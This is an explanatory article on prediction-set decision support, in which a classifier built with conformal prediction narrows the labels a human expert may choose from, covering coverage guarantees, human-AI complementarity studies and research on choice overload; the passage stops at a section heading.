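# Prediction sets that restrict human experts to answers selected by an AI

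## What does it mean to hold an expert to answers picked by an AI?

A prediction-set system is a form of decision support in which an AI model shortens a list of possible answers and a person makes the final choice from those left. For example, a viewer might have to identify what is in a photograph so noisy that little more than a dark four-legged shape is visible. There are sixteen possible answers: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles, such as a truck or a boat, and six household objects, such as a clock or a chair. An AI model processes the same photograph and cuts the list to bear, dog and cat. The viewer has to pick one of these three, even if the shape is an elephant and all three are wrong.

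The photograph in the example is invented, but the task comes from *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), in which 2,751 crowd workers labelled 1,200 noisy photographs online. Each of the sixteen names is a *label*, and the correct one for a given photograph is the *true label*. The AI model is a *classifier*, which gives every label a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for labels it rates as more likely. The system puts the labels with high enough scores in the *prediction set*. The *set size* is the number of labels in the set, which is three in the example. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Designers usually build the sets with conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to reach a coverage chosen in advance.

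In this field, "expert" means the person who makes the choice, whatever their training. The experts in the photograph task were crowd workers, and most experiments on such systems have used people like them.

### From a suggestion to a restriction

A designer can do three things with a prediction set. The least restrictive is to show it next to the question and let the person choose any label. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) studied this option. In its first experiment, 30 people recruited online labelled 18 photographs from a dataset with 100 labels. Half saw the classifier's single best guess and half saw a prediction set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but the people who saw sets reported more trust in the model.

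Under *lenient enforcement*, the system encourages the person to choose from the set but allows other answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let participants pick a label outside the set through an "Other" option. They also count the design of Babbar and colleagues as lenient, though lenient enforcement differs only slightly from showing a set.

Under *strict enforcement*, experts cannot choose an answer outside the AI's list. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues proposed this in a 2022 preprint, *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, which appeared the following year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. At that stage, no one had used the system, and their evidence came from simulation. They fitted a statistical model of choice to records of how people had labelled photographs unaided, then calculated how such people would do with a shorter list.

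### Why a single recommendation is hard to use

Most decision-support systems recommend one label, and the person decides each time whether to follow it. A classifier is more reliable on some cases than on others, and someone who always follows it will make all of its errors, so the benefit depends on telling good recommendations from bad ones. Straitouri and colleagues start by observing that people often do this poorly, and sometimes would have done better with no recommendation.

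Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two experiments that show how much results depend on this skill. Both used the same interface, the same pool of crowd workers and an AI that was right 73% of the time, and in both the workers made the final decision. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by copying it every time. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

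Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the unaided person, the AI and the final answer were each right or wrong. The final answers beat the AI alone only if people correct more of the AI's wrong answers than they change right answers to wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, people introduced 4 more errors per hundred cases than they corrected, while with the birds they corrected 17 more than they introduced. Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less often, so the combination can fail to beat the AI.

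Even a perfectly rational person may find it hard to guarantee that using an AI won't leave them worse off on average than ignoring it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models such a person, who knows how good their own information is but is unsure how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. If the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, a cautious rule for mixing the two predictions gives the guarantee, provided the AI's predictions track the truth to some minimum degree. If the errors tend to run in the same direction, the guarantee is much harder to get and requires a better AI or a weaker human. Byun and Wilder compared people with large language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors did run in the same direction.

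### Complementarity, and how hard it is to get

The usual standard for such systems is *complementarity*, sometimes called synergy, which means that the expert with the system is more accurate than either the expert or the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists several limits of this standard. It is purely relative, so an inaccurate human and an inaccurate AI can meet it by being slightly more accurate together. Nobody can check it until the true answers are known. It also ignores how large the gain is and how much time and effort it took.

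Vaccaro and colleagues tested human-AI combinations against this standard in a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options, such as labelling photographs (g = −0.27). Relative skill mattered most, as the combination did much worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54) but beat both when the human was better alone (g = 0.46).

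These averages combine very different experiments and do not give the fraction of studies in which complementarity appeared, though the bird pictures show that it can. The results also vary with the date of the studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

The loss has not vanished with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the figures. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons,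 because most studies never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which matters when studies use them in place of professionals.

The 2024 result has a more hopeful reading. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind it and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Results were somewhat better in those conditions (g = 0.12, against −0.17 elsewhere), but neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied feedback experimentally. Perhaps people can learn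 to judge a recommendation if they get feedback, which would offer an alternative to strict enforcement, but the evidence is still thin.

Under strict enforcement, the person no longer judges whether to accept a recommendation and only chooses among the labels that remain. Straitouri and colleagues add that people who face many alternatives tend to narrow them down before deciding anyway, so the system takes over a step they would have taken themselves. Strict enforcement also divides the work, with the AI eliminating labels and the person picking from the rest. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance.

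Straitouri and colleagues compare their expert to a pilot whose aircraft restricts some actions in normal operation, and they say in a footnote that in extreme circumstances the expert should still be able to "essentially switch off the system". In the later experiment with crowd workers, the strict questionnaires listed only the labels in the set, so the results describe how people perform when they cannot switch off the restriction. Letting experts switch it off would bring back some of the original difficulty, since they would have to judge when circumstances are extreme enough to do so.

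### What strict enforcement does to accuracy

Under strict enforcement a person can be right only if the true label is in the set. Cases where it is missing contribute nothing, and so:

**accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the true label is in the set**

Straitouri and colleagues estimate an expert's accuracy by adding up the chances of success over the cases whose sets contain the true label and counting zero for the rest. On the noisy photographs, crowd workers choosing from all sixteen labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

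| Set offered | Coverage | Accuracy when the true label is in the set | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen labels, every time | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Only the classifier's top label, every time | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.848 |
| Sets of varying size (invented figures) | 0.950 | 0.920 | 0.874 |

The first row shows the person working alone and the second shows the AI alone. Every strict system lies between these extremes, and it achieves complementarity if the product in the last column exceeds both 0.760 and 0.848. The product cannot exceed coverage, so a system with coverage below 0.848 cannot achieve complementarity, however good the people are. At a coverage of 0.95, people would have to be right in more than 89% of the cases where the set contains the true label. Shorter sets therefore have to make the choice a good deal easier to make up for the true labels they drop. Lenient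 enforcement adds a second term to the product, for cases where the set lacks the true label and the person goes outside it and answers correctly. But people may also go outside sets that contain the true label, and in the crowd-worker experiment strict enforcement gave the higher accuracy.

If a set omits the true label, an expert who must choose from it will be wrong, even if they recognise the right answer at once. At a coverage of 0.95, this happens in one case out of twenty. How much accuracy the restriction loses in these cases depends on how people would have answered without it. In a second experiment by Babbar and colleagues, 30 people saw three photographs with sets that held only wrong labels. They were free to answer outside the set, but about 93% of their answers came from it. People who saw the same photographs with no set did better, though not well. The classifier had low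 confidence on these photographs, so the finding may not apply to cases that a person would find easy.

Some methods of building prediction sets occasionally produce an empty set, so they need a rule for those cases. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez gave their participants the full list of labels when this happened. The formula still holds if coverage refers to the labels that people could actually choose from.

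The *singleton*, a set of one, is at the other end of the scale. The expert can only click the one available label, so the AI alone decides the answer. A correct label is recorded as the expert's correct answer, and nobody can correct a wrong one. Figures for "expert accuracy with the system" therefore include cases in which the expert made no decision. These cases can account for the whole gain in accuracy. In one simulation, based on a photograph task with ten labels and very accurate classifiers, Straitouri and colleagues assumed that a shorter list didn't help people choose unless it contained only the correct label. The simulated expert still scored higher with the system than without it, because so many of the sets were singletons containing the true label.

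## How does conformal prediction choose the candidate answers?

A set may hold one label, several or none, depending on the minimum score a label needs to be included. A minimum picked by hand, such as 0.30, has no dependable meaning because the scores of modern classifiers are unreliable as probabilities. Labels with a score of 0.30 might be correct half the time or almost never. Conformal prediction sets the minimum by checking the scores against past cases. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes it as a mainstream way to measure the uncertainty of AI predictions.

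Prediction-set systems mostly use split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to train the classifier and to set the limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a short procedure that works with any classifier.

### From scores to a set

The designer starts with a trained classifier and a *calibration set*, which consists of m past cases with known answers. The classifier must not have trained on these cases, because it would then tend to score their true labels higher than the true labels of new cases. For each calibration case, the designer takes the classifier's score for the true label and subtracts it from 1:

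**s = 1 − the classifier's score for the true label**

The result, s, is the *conformal score*. It is close to 0 if the classifier gave the right answer a high score, and close to 1 if it gave that answer a low score.

The designer then chooses α, the miss rate they are willing to tolerate, and sorts the m conformal scores from smallest to largest. The *cut-off* is the score in position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. When a new case arrives, nobody knows its true label, so the system tries every label in turn. It subtracts the label's classifier score from 1, and the label enters the set if the result does not exceed the cut-off. (Straitouri and colleagues require the result to be strictly below the cut-off, which makes a difference only when the two are exactly equal.)

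Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with conformal scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.95, and α is 0.2. Then (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. The prediction set therefore includes every label with a classifier score of at least 0.30.

The table applies this cut-off to three invented photographs with four possible answers, along with the cut-offs for a larger and a smaller α.

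| Classifier's scores for bear, dog, cat, elephant | Set at α = 0.3 (cut-off 0.48) | Set at α = 0.2 (cut-off 0.70) | Set at α = 0.1 (cut-off 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 | bear | bear | bear, dog |
| 0.46, 0.37, 0.13, 0.04 | empty | bear, dog | bear, dog, cat |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | empty | empty | all four |

At α = 0.2, the set for the photograph with one clear favourite contains only that label, and the set for the photograph with two strong candidates contains both. For the last photograph, the classifier spreads its scores so evenly that no label reaches 0.30, so the set is empty.

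In every row, labels join the set as α falls and none leaves, a property called *nesting*. This happens because a smaller α moves the cut-off up the sorted list, and a label that met the lower cut-off also meets the higher one. Labels also join in order of the classifier's scores, highest first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels that score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Whatever the value of α, the set can only be empty or contain the top label, the top two or all three. It can't contain the second and third labels without the first, even if that set would suit the expert better.

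Straitouri and colleagues point out that once the calibration set is fixed, a designer has only m different systems to compare, because the cut-off has to be one of the m calibration scores. In the example there are nine systems.

### What systems do with an empty set

Empty sets are most common when α is larger than the classifier's error rate. Suppose a classifier's top label is right 95% of the time, and the designer sets α at 0.2 and gets coverage of exactly 80%. If every set included the top label, coverage would be at least 95%. Coverage can be 80% only if the system leaves out even the top label, and so returns an empty set, in at least 15% of cases.

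When a prediction set was empty, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used the full list of labels instead. This can only raise coverage, because an empty set never contains the true label. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) instead keep the top-ranked label in every set, however low its score.

These fallbacks have opposite effects when the classifier is least certain. For the last photograph in the table, an expert given the full list decides without help, while one given only the top label has to answer "bear", even though the classifier gave it a score of just 0.28.

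An empty set can also serve as a warning. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that returns an empty set when a second model finds that a case doesn't resemble the data the classifier was built for. That would suit a setting where somebody can take over the case, but it doesn't help an expert who must pick from the set.

### Why the coverage guarantee holds

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee:

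**1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)**

With nine calibration cases and α = 0.2, coverage is between 80% and 90%. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit is a tenth of a percentage point above the lower one. The upper limit holds only if no two conformal scores are equal, which a designer can ensure by adding tiny random noise to the scores.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case is of the same kind as the nine calibration cases, the conformal score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the ten true-label scores. The set contains the true label if this score does not exceed the eighth smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has a probability of 8/10. In general, the probability is ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ divided by m + 1. Because of the rounding up, this is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(m +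 1).

The formula uses m + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the other m. For 95% coverage from nine cases, it requires the tenth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every label enters the set. Taking 95% of nine instead, rounded up, would make the ninth and largest score the cut-off and give coverage of only 90%. In general, every label enters the set whenever α is below 1/(m + 1), which includes any target of 100% coverage.

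The argument relies on *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes this as the idea that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. Photographs from a fixed collection are also exchangeable if they are shuffled and then split into a calibration set and a test set, even though they are not independent, since each photograph drawn changes what is left. If conditions change after calibration, the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

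The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the scores were random noise, the sets would reach the chosen coverage, because they would be random selections of labels large enough to do so. A poor classifier therefore produces large sets. An expert restricted to such sets would lose few true labels but would still have to do most of the work of ruling out wrong ones.

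### Coverage for a particular patient, class or group

The guarantee is an average over cases. If a system has 95% coverage, about 95% of all the patients who go through it will have a set that contains their disease. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D, and for whom such a system produces the set {B, D}. They take this to mean that the patient has B or D with 95% probability. The guarantee does not support that conclusion, because this patient may be of a kind for whom the sets usually omit the correct disease.

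Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the problem with two groups, A and B, which make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the sets always contain the true label for people in group A and never for people in group B, coverage is exactly 90% and the system meets its target. But a doctor who had to choose from these sets would misdiagnose everyone in group B, however skilled the doctor was.

Coverage can also vary with set size. Suppose half of all sets contain only one label, which is correct 91% of the time, while the larger sets contain the true label 99% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%, but the single-label sets are wrong 9% of the time, and experts in a strict system cannot overrule them. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately for each range of set sizes.

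A guarantee for every individual case would be better, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove this for data in which exact cases never recur, as is roughly true of photographs. Since the calibration set contains no copy of the new photograph, a method cannot use it to rule out an unexpected true label for that exact photograph. To protect against every such possibility, the method would have to include each label with a probability of at least 1 − α for every photograph. With sixteen labels and α = 0.05, its sets would contain at least 15.2 labels on average.

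Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each group if the designer defines the groups before looking at the calibration data. The system then calculates a separate cut-off for each group, using only that group's calibration cases. It can do the same for each true label, so that photographs of elephants, for example, get the same minimum coverage as photographs of dogs. To decide whether to include "elephant" in a set, the system compares that label's conformal score only with the scores of calibration photographs that really show elephants.

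These guarantees need more data. At α = 0.05, a label needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own before the system can exclude it, so sixteen labels need at least 304 cases, with 19 for each. A rare disease with fewer than 19 cases would appear in every patient's set. That is safe for patients who have the disease, but it makes everyone else's set longer.

### Other ways to score the labels

A designer can also make coverage more even by changing the conformal score. The basic score gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to give too little coverage on hard cases and too much on easy ones. They present *adaptive prediction sets* (APS) as an improvement. APS ranks the labels by classifier score, and its conformal score is the sum of the classifier scores for the true label and every label ranked above it.

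For a new case, APS adds labels in the same order until the total reaches the cut-off, and it includes the label that reaches it, so the set is never empty. With an invented cut-off of 0.90, the photograph in the table with a clear favourite gets two labels, bear and dog, because its total is 0.84 after one label and 0.94 after two. The photograph with two strong candidates gets three labels. The photograph with evenly spread scores gets all four, which makes more sense than an empty set when no label stands out.

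APS sets can become very long when there are hundreds of labels, because the many tiny scores at the bottom of the ranking are mostly noise. Two variants deal with this in different ways:

- RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets) adds a fixed penalty to the running total for every place below a chosen rank, which keeps most low-ranked labels out.
- SAPS (sorted adaptive prediction sets) keeps only the classifier's highest score and replaces the others with a fixed amount per rank. The set then depends on how high the top score is and on the order of the remaining labels, but not on their exact scores.

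The guarantee holds for all of these scores because the argument about ranks works with any conformal score that the designer fixes in advance. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used RAPS with people recruited online, who saw the sets but could choose other labels. For photographs of everyday objects, with 20 possible labels, the sets contained 1.68 labels on average and included the true one 94% of the time.

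### Choosing α after looking at the calibration data

The usual guarantee assumes that the designer chose α without looking at the calibration data. The designer of a strict system would rather try many values and keep the one that makes experts most accurate. If the designer uses the calibration cases to make that choice, those cases are no longer interchangeable with the new case, which had no influence on it, so the argument about ranks fails.

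Suppose a designer draws two separate calibration sets of nine cases for the same classifier, calculates the cut-off for α = 0.2 from each, and keeps the lower one because it gives shorter prediction sets. Either cut-off alone would give 80% coverage on average. But a cut-off is often low just because the calibration cases happened to be easy, so the lower of the two gives only about 73%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates set a similar exercise in which someone calibrates two models and picks the one with the smaller error on the calibration data. The guarantee fails there too, even though all the cases are exchangeable.

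Another weakness of the usual guarantee is that it averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. A real system uses only one, and its coverage on future cases may be higher or lower than the average. With nine calibration cases and α = 0.2, about one calibration set in five gives coverage below 70%. Coverage varies much less with larger calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and they consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

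Straitouri and colleagues use a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which applies to the particular calibration set that the designer has. The designer chooses a margin ε and a small risk δ. If the calibration set is large enough, then with probability 1 − δ the prediction sets built from it have coverage within ε of 1 − α. This guarantee requires the cases to be independent draws from the same source, not just exchangeable.

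This guarantee applies only to a single value of α fixed in advance. To search through all m values safely, the designer needs the guarantee to hold for all of them at once, which requires more data. The chance that coverage falls more than Δ below its target is at most e^(−2mΔ²) for one value of α, according to a bound in the textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates. With 3,000 calibration cases and a Δ of five percentage points, that is about 3 in 10 million. Summed over all 3,000 possible values, it is still less than 0.1%. With 1,000 cases, the same sum is more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. A designer with less data can choose α on one set of cases and then use a fresh set to fix the cut-off, which restores the usual guarantee.

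## Does research on choice give reason to expect that fewer options help?

Requiring experts to choose from the prediction set improves accuracy only if they choose better from a shorter list by enough to make up for the cases where the list omits the true label. Straitouri and colleagues argued that a shorter list would help, citing research on how people narrow their options before deciding. Later work on prediction sets also cited research on whether having too many options does harm.

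### How people narrow their own options

Someone buying a car rules out most models on simple grounds such as price and looks closely at the handful left, which marketing researchers call a *consideration set*. Straitouri and colleagues cite three works on this habit. Wright and Barbour (1977) wrote about decisions that people make in phases, Beach (1993) about screening before choice, and Ben-Akiva and Boccara (1995) about statistical models for choices in which the researcher can't observe the shortlist.

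One way to screen is *elimination by aspects*, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. The chooser picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats with another feature. A viewer who can make out an animal in a noisy photograph drops the eleven labels for vehicles and household objects at once and has five left.

This habit of screening supports prediction sets less than it first appears to. If the viewer has already dropped those eleven labels, a system that removes them saves a little effort but changes no answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez cite the same three works to support the claim that a larger set makes the task harder, but screening is also a reason to expect a long list to do little harm.

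Who makes the shortlist also matters. People draw on their own knowledge to make a shortlist, so they tend to remove labels they would not have chosen anyway, and they can return to a discarded option if the remaining ones look wrong. A classifier draws on different information, so it can remove a wrong label that the person finds tempting and would have kept. But it can also remove the correct label when the person favours it, and under strict enforcement the person can no longer choose it.

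### Choice overload

*Choice overload* is the idea that extra options can leave people worse off, such as by making them less likely to choose anything or less satisfied with what they chose. The best-known evidence comes from Iyengar and Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers approached the larger display, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. In a second experiment, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those with 30 options found choosing more enjoyable but also harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

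Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report that a version of the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket found no overload, and neither did attempts with chocolates and jelly beans. They also pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically zero. The results varied more than chance would explain, with a few large effects in each direction. Published studies found more overload than unpublished ones. People with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options.

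Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and were more positive. They identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The task is difficult, for example because time is short.
- The options are hard to compare.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People mainly want to keep their effort low.

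After accounting for these conditions, they found that a larger assortment had a significant overall effect. This is compatible with an average effect near zero, since overload in some studies can cancel out the benefits of variety in others. The two groups disagree more about whether anyone can reliably predict when overload will occur.

The usual test may also be too weak. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that a larger selection should normally sell more, because it is more likely to include something a shopper likes. If 12% of shoppers would buy from a table of six jams, and each shopper's liking for one jam is independent of their liking for the others, about 40% should buy from a table of 24. Sales of 20% would therefore indicate serious overload, but the usual test counts overload only if sales fall below 12%. Dean and colleagues ran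 an experiment with a stricter test and found overload that the usual test would probably have missed. They chose the task because it was likely to produce overload, so their result shows that overload can go undetected but is little help in estimating how common it is.

Newer studies have also found harm from extra options. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), people reported more overload and confusion when they chose a favourite from 24 pictures of mugs than from four. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes an experiment on Alibaba's shopping sites. More than 1.6 million shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but had not bought it received a message recommending between one and four products. Purchases were highest with two recommendations and fell with three or four.

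### From shopping to questions with a right answer

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez cite research on choice overload to justify assuming that experts do at least as well, on average, with a smaller set if it still contains the true label. They call this assumption *interventional monotonicity*. Their sources include the meta-analysis by Chernev and colleagues, which covers satisfaction, confidence, regret, putting off a choice and switching to another option. They also cite *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice*, in which Kuksov and Villas-Boas (2010) model the costs to consumers of searching for and evaluating products. Neither work is about how often people find a correct answer.

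The most famous sign of choice overload is leaving without buying. In the Alibaba experiment, about two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from shoppers who didn't start looking at the products. People labelling photographs have to answer, so this part of the effect has no counterpart in their task.

Some conditions that encourage overload could still arise. Doctors often compare diseases with similar symptoms under time pressure, and crowd workers may well want to keep their effort low. But overload is less likely when people know the options and already have favourites, which is why experimenters used exotic jams. Crowd workers know what a dog and a clock look like, and specialists know the diseases in their field. If expertise in diagnosis works like expertise in shopping, overload research predicts the smallest benefit for the professionals whom designers most hope to help.

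The number of options differs too. In the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled, the small assortments averaged seven options and the large ones 34. A prediction set for the noisy photographs might cut sixteen labels to two or three, so even the small assortments are often longer than a prediction set. Dean and colleagues did find signs of overload in much smaller sets, when the number of alternatives to a default option rose from one to two.

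The overload findings are also averages over many people, so at most they could support interventional monotonicity, which is itself about averages. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also use them to motivate *counterfactual monotonicity*, but an average can't establish this stronger assumption. Under it, a smaller set containing the true label never turns a right answer into a wrong one for any expert in any single case.

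### A choice experiment with a best answer

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) comes closer to a labelling task because its experiment had an objectively best option. In the experiment, 22 New York University students chose among amounts of money written out in words as additions and subtractions. They had no time limit and received the value of their choice in two randomly drawn rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which they did not choose the largest amount.

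| Number of options | Missed the best, with three operations per option | Missed the best, with seven operations per option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% |
| 20 | 22% | 56% |
| 40 | 29% | 65% |

To find out why, Caplin and colleagues ran another version with 76 students and recorded how their provisional choices changed over time. Most students worked through the options one by one and stopped when they found a good enough amount. Those who started at the top of the screen did poorly when the best amounts were near the bottom. A rival explanation, that students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes, fitted the data badly.

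This is evidence that people can miss the best answer because the list is long. It probably applies best where each option takes separate work to check, as when a doctor compares a patient's symptoms with dozens of possible diseases. Someone labeling a photograph studies one image and compares it with sixteen familiar names, so each extra name takes much less effort.

In another respect, the experiment understates the case for a short list. Caplin and colleagues drew the amounts in such a way that the best of 40 was worth about $5 more on average than the best of ten. With the simpler sums, the average loss from missing the best amount rose by less than $2, from $0.41 with ten options to $2.30 with 40. The students could therefore expect to earn more from the long list even though they missed the best option more often. In a labelling task, extra options bring no such gain once the list contains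 the true label, because every other label is wrong.

### What removing wrong answers does by itself

Removing wrong labels can raise accuracy even if it doesn't help people think. Suppose people see noisy photographs of dogs and can choose from all sixteen labels, and 60% of their answers are "dog", 20% are "cat", 10% are "bear" and the other 10% are spread over the remaining labels. If a system restricts them to "dog" and "cat", the 20% of answers that went to other labels must go to one of those two, and accuracy rises unless all of them go to "cat".

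A common assumption about where they go is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in 1959. It holds that removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. The odds of "dog" against "cat" were three to one with the full list, so they are still three to one with the short list, and accuracy rises to 75%. For photographs with the same true label, the general rule is:

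**accuracy when the true label is in the set = unaided accuracy ÷ (1 − share of unaided answers that went to the removed labels)**

In this example, the rule gives 0.60 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.75. If the set contains only "dog", the removed labels account for 40% of unaided answers, and the rule gives 0.60 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 1, or 100%, as it should when only one answer is allowed.

The gain depends on which labels the system removes and hardly at all on how many. Removing only "cat" would raise accuracy to 75%, as much as removing the fourteen labels other than "dog" and "cat". A classifier that confuses dogs with cats, as people do, will tend to leave both labels in the set, which loses much of the possible gain.

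Straitouri and colleagues rely on this assumption when they tune their system, because the multinomial logit model they use to predict experts' choices includes it. They acknowledge that many experiments have found violations of it.

Similarity between options causes one kind of violation. People who mistook a dog for a cat had recognized that it was an animal, so if "cat" is removed, they are more likely to switch to "dog" or "bear" than to "clock". If nearly all of them switched to "dog", accuracy would be close to 80% instead of 75%.

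The assumption can also mislead when applied to averages. Suppose half the dog photographs are clear and everyone labels them correctly, while in the other half people answer "dog" 20% of the time, "cat" 40%, "bear" 20% and something else 20%. The averages are the same as before. But if the set contains only "dog" and "cat", accuracy is 100% on the clear photographs and 33% on the others, or 67% overall. The rule predicts 75% from the pooled figures, even though the odds stay the same within each half. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a version of their model that separates cases by difficulty, which should reduce this error.

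They tested how much violations matter by simulating experts who shift some of their answers from removed labels to the wrong labels still in the set. In the example with only "dog" and "cat" left, accuracy is 75% with no shift, 67% with half the full shift and 60% with the full shift, which is no better than with the full list. With very accurate classifiers, the simulated experts benefited even with the full shift, because many sets contained only the correct label.

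### Decoys

A *decoy effect* could reverse the benefit of a shorter list, whereas in the simulation that benefit can at most disappear. Suppose a shop sells a cheap phone with little memory and an expensive phone with a lot, then adds a third that costs as much as the expensive one but has somewhat less memory. Hardly anyone buys the third phone, but it makes the expensive one look like good value and draws buyers away from the cheap one. Huber and colleagues reported effects of this kind in 1982. Such effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the third phone changes the relative odds of people choosing the other two.

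If labels worked in the same way, removing a wrong one could lower accuracy. For a photograph of a dog, "dog" might look like a better match when "bear" is also listed, and some people would switch to "cat" if "bear" were removed. This would violate interventional monotonicity, because the smaller set would still contain the true label. Decoys usually depend on a trade-off, such as price against quality. A list of animal names has no such trade-off, so decoys may be less of a problem in labelling than in shops.

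If the cases are similarly difficult, the independence rule also gives a rough way to separate the accuracy gained by removing wrong answers from any gained because a shorter list helps people judge better. In the dog example, the rise from 60% to 75% requires no change in how people look at the photograph. A rise to 85% would suggest that the shorter list had also helped them judge, perhaps because they knew to look for features that distinguish dogs from cats. Research on choice gives fairly good reason to expect that a shorter list will feel easier, but much weaker reason to expect that it will improve judgment, except where each option takes real work to check. The gain from removing wrong answers is a safer expectation, but it depends on the classifier removing the wrong labels that people would otherwise have chosen.

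## Are people more accurate when they cannot leave the set?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that crowd workers labelled noisy photographs more accurately when given a strict version of their system, which only allowed answers from the set, than when given a lenient version, which allowed any answer. This held across the whole range of competitive cut-offs. They present the result as mildly surprising, since only the lenient version lets people answer correctly when the system has dropped the true label.

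### The photographs

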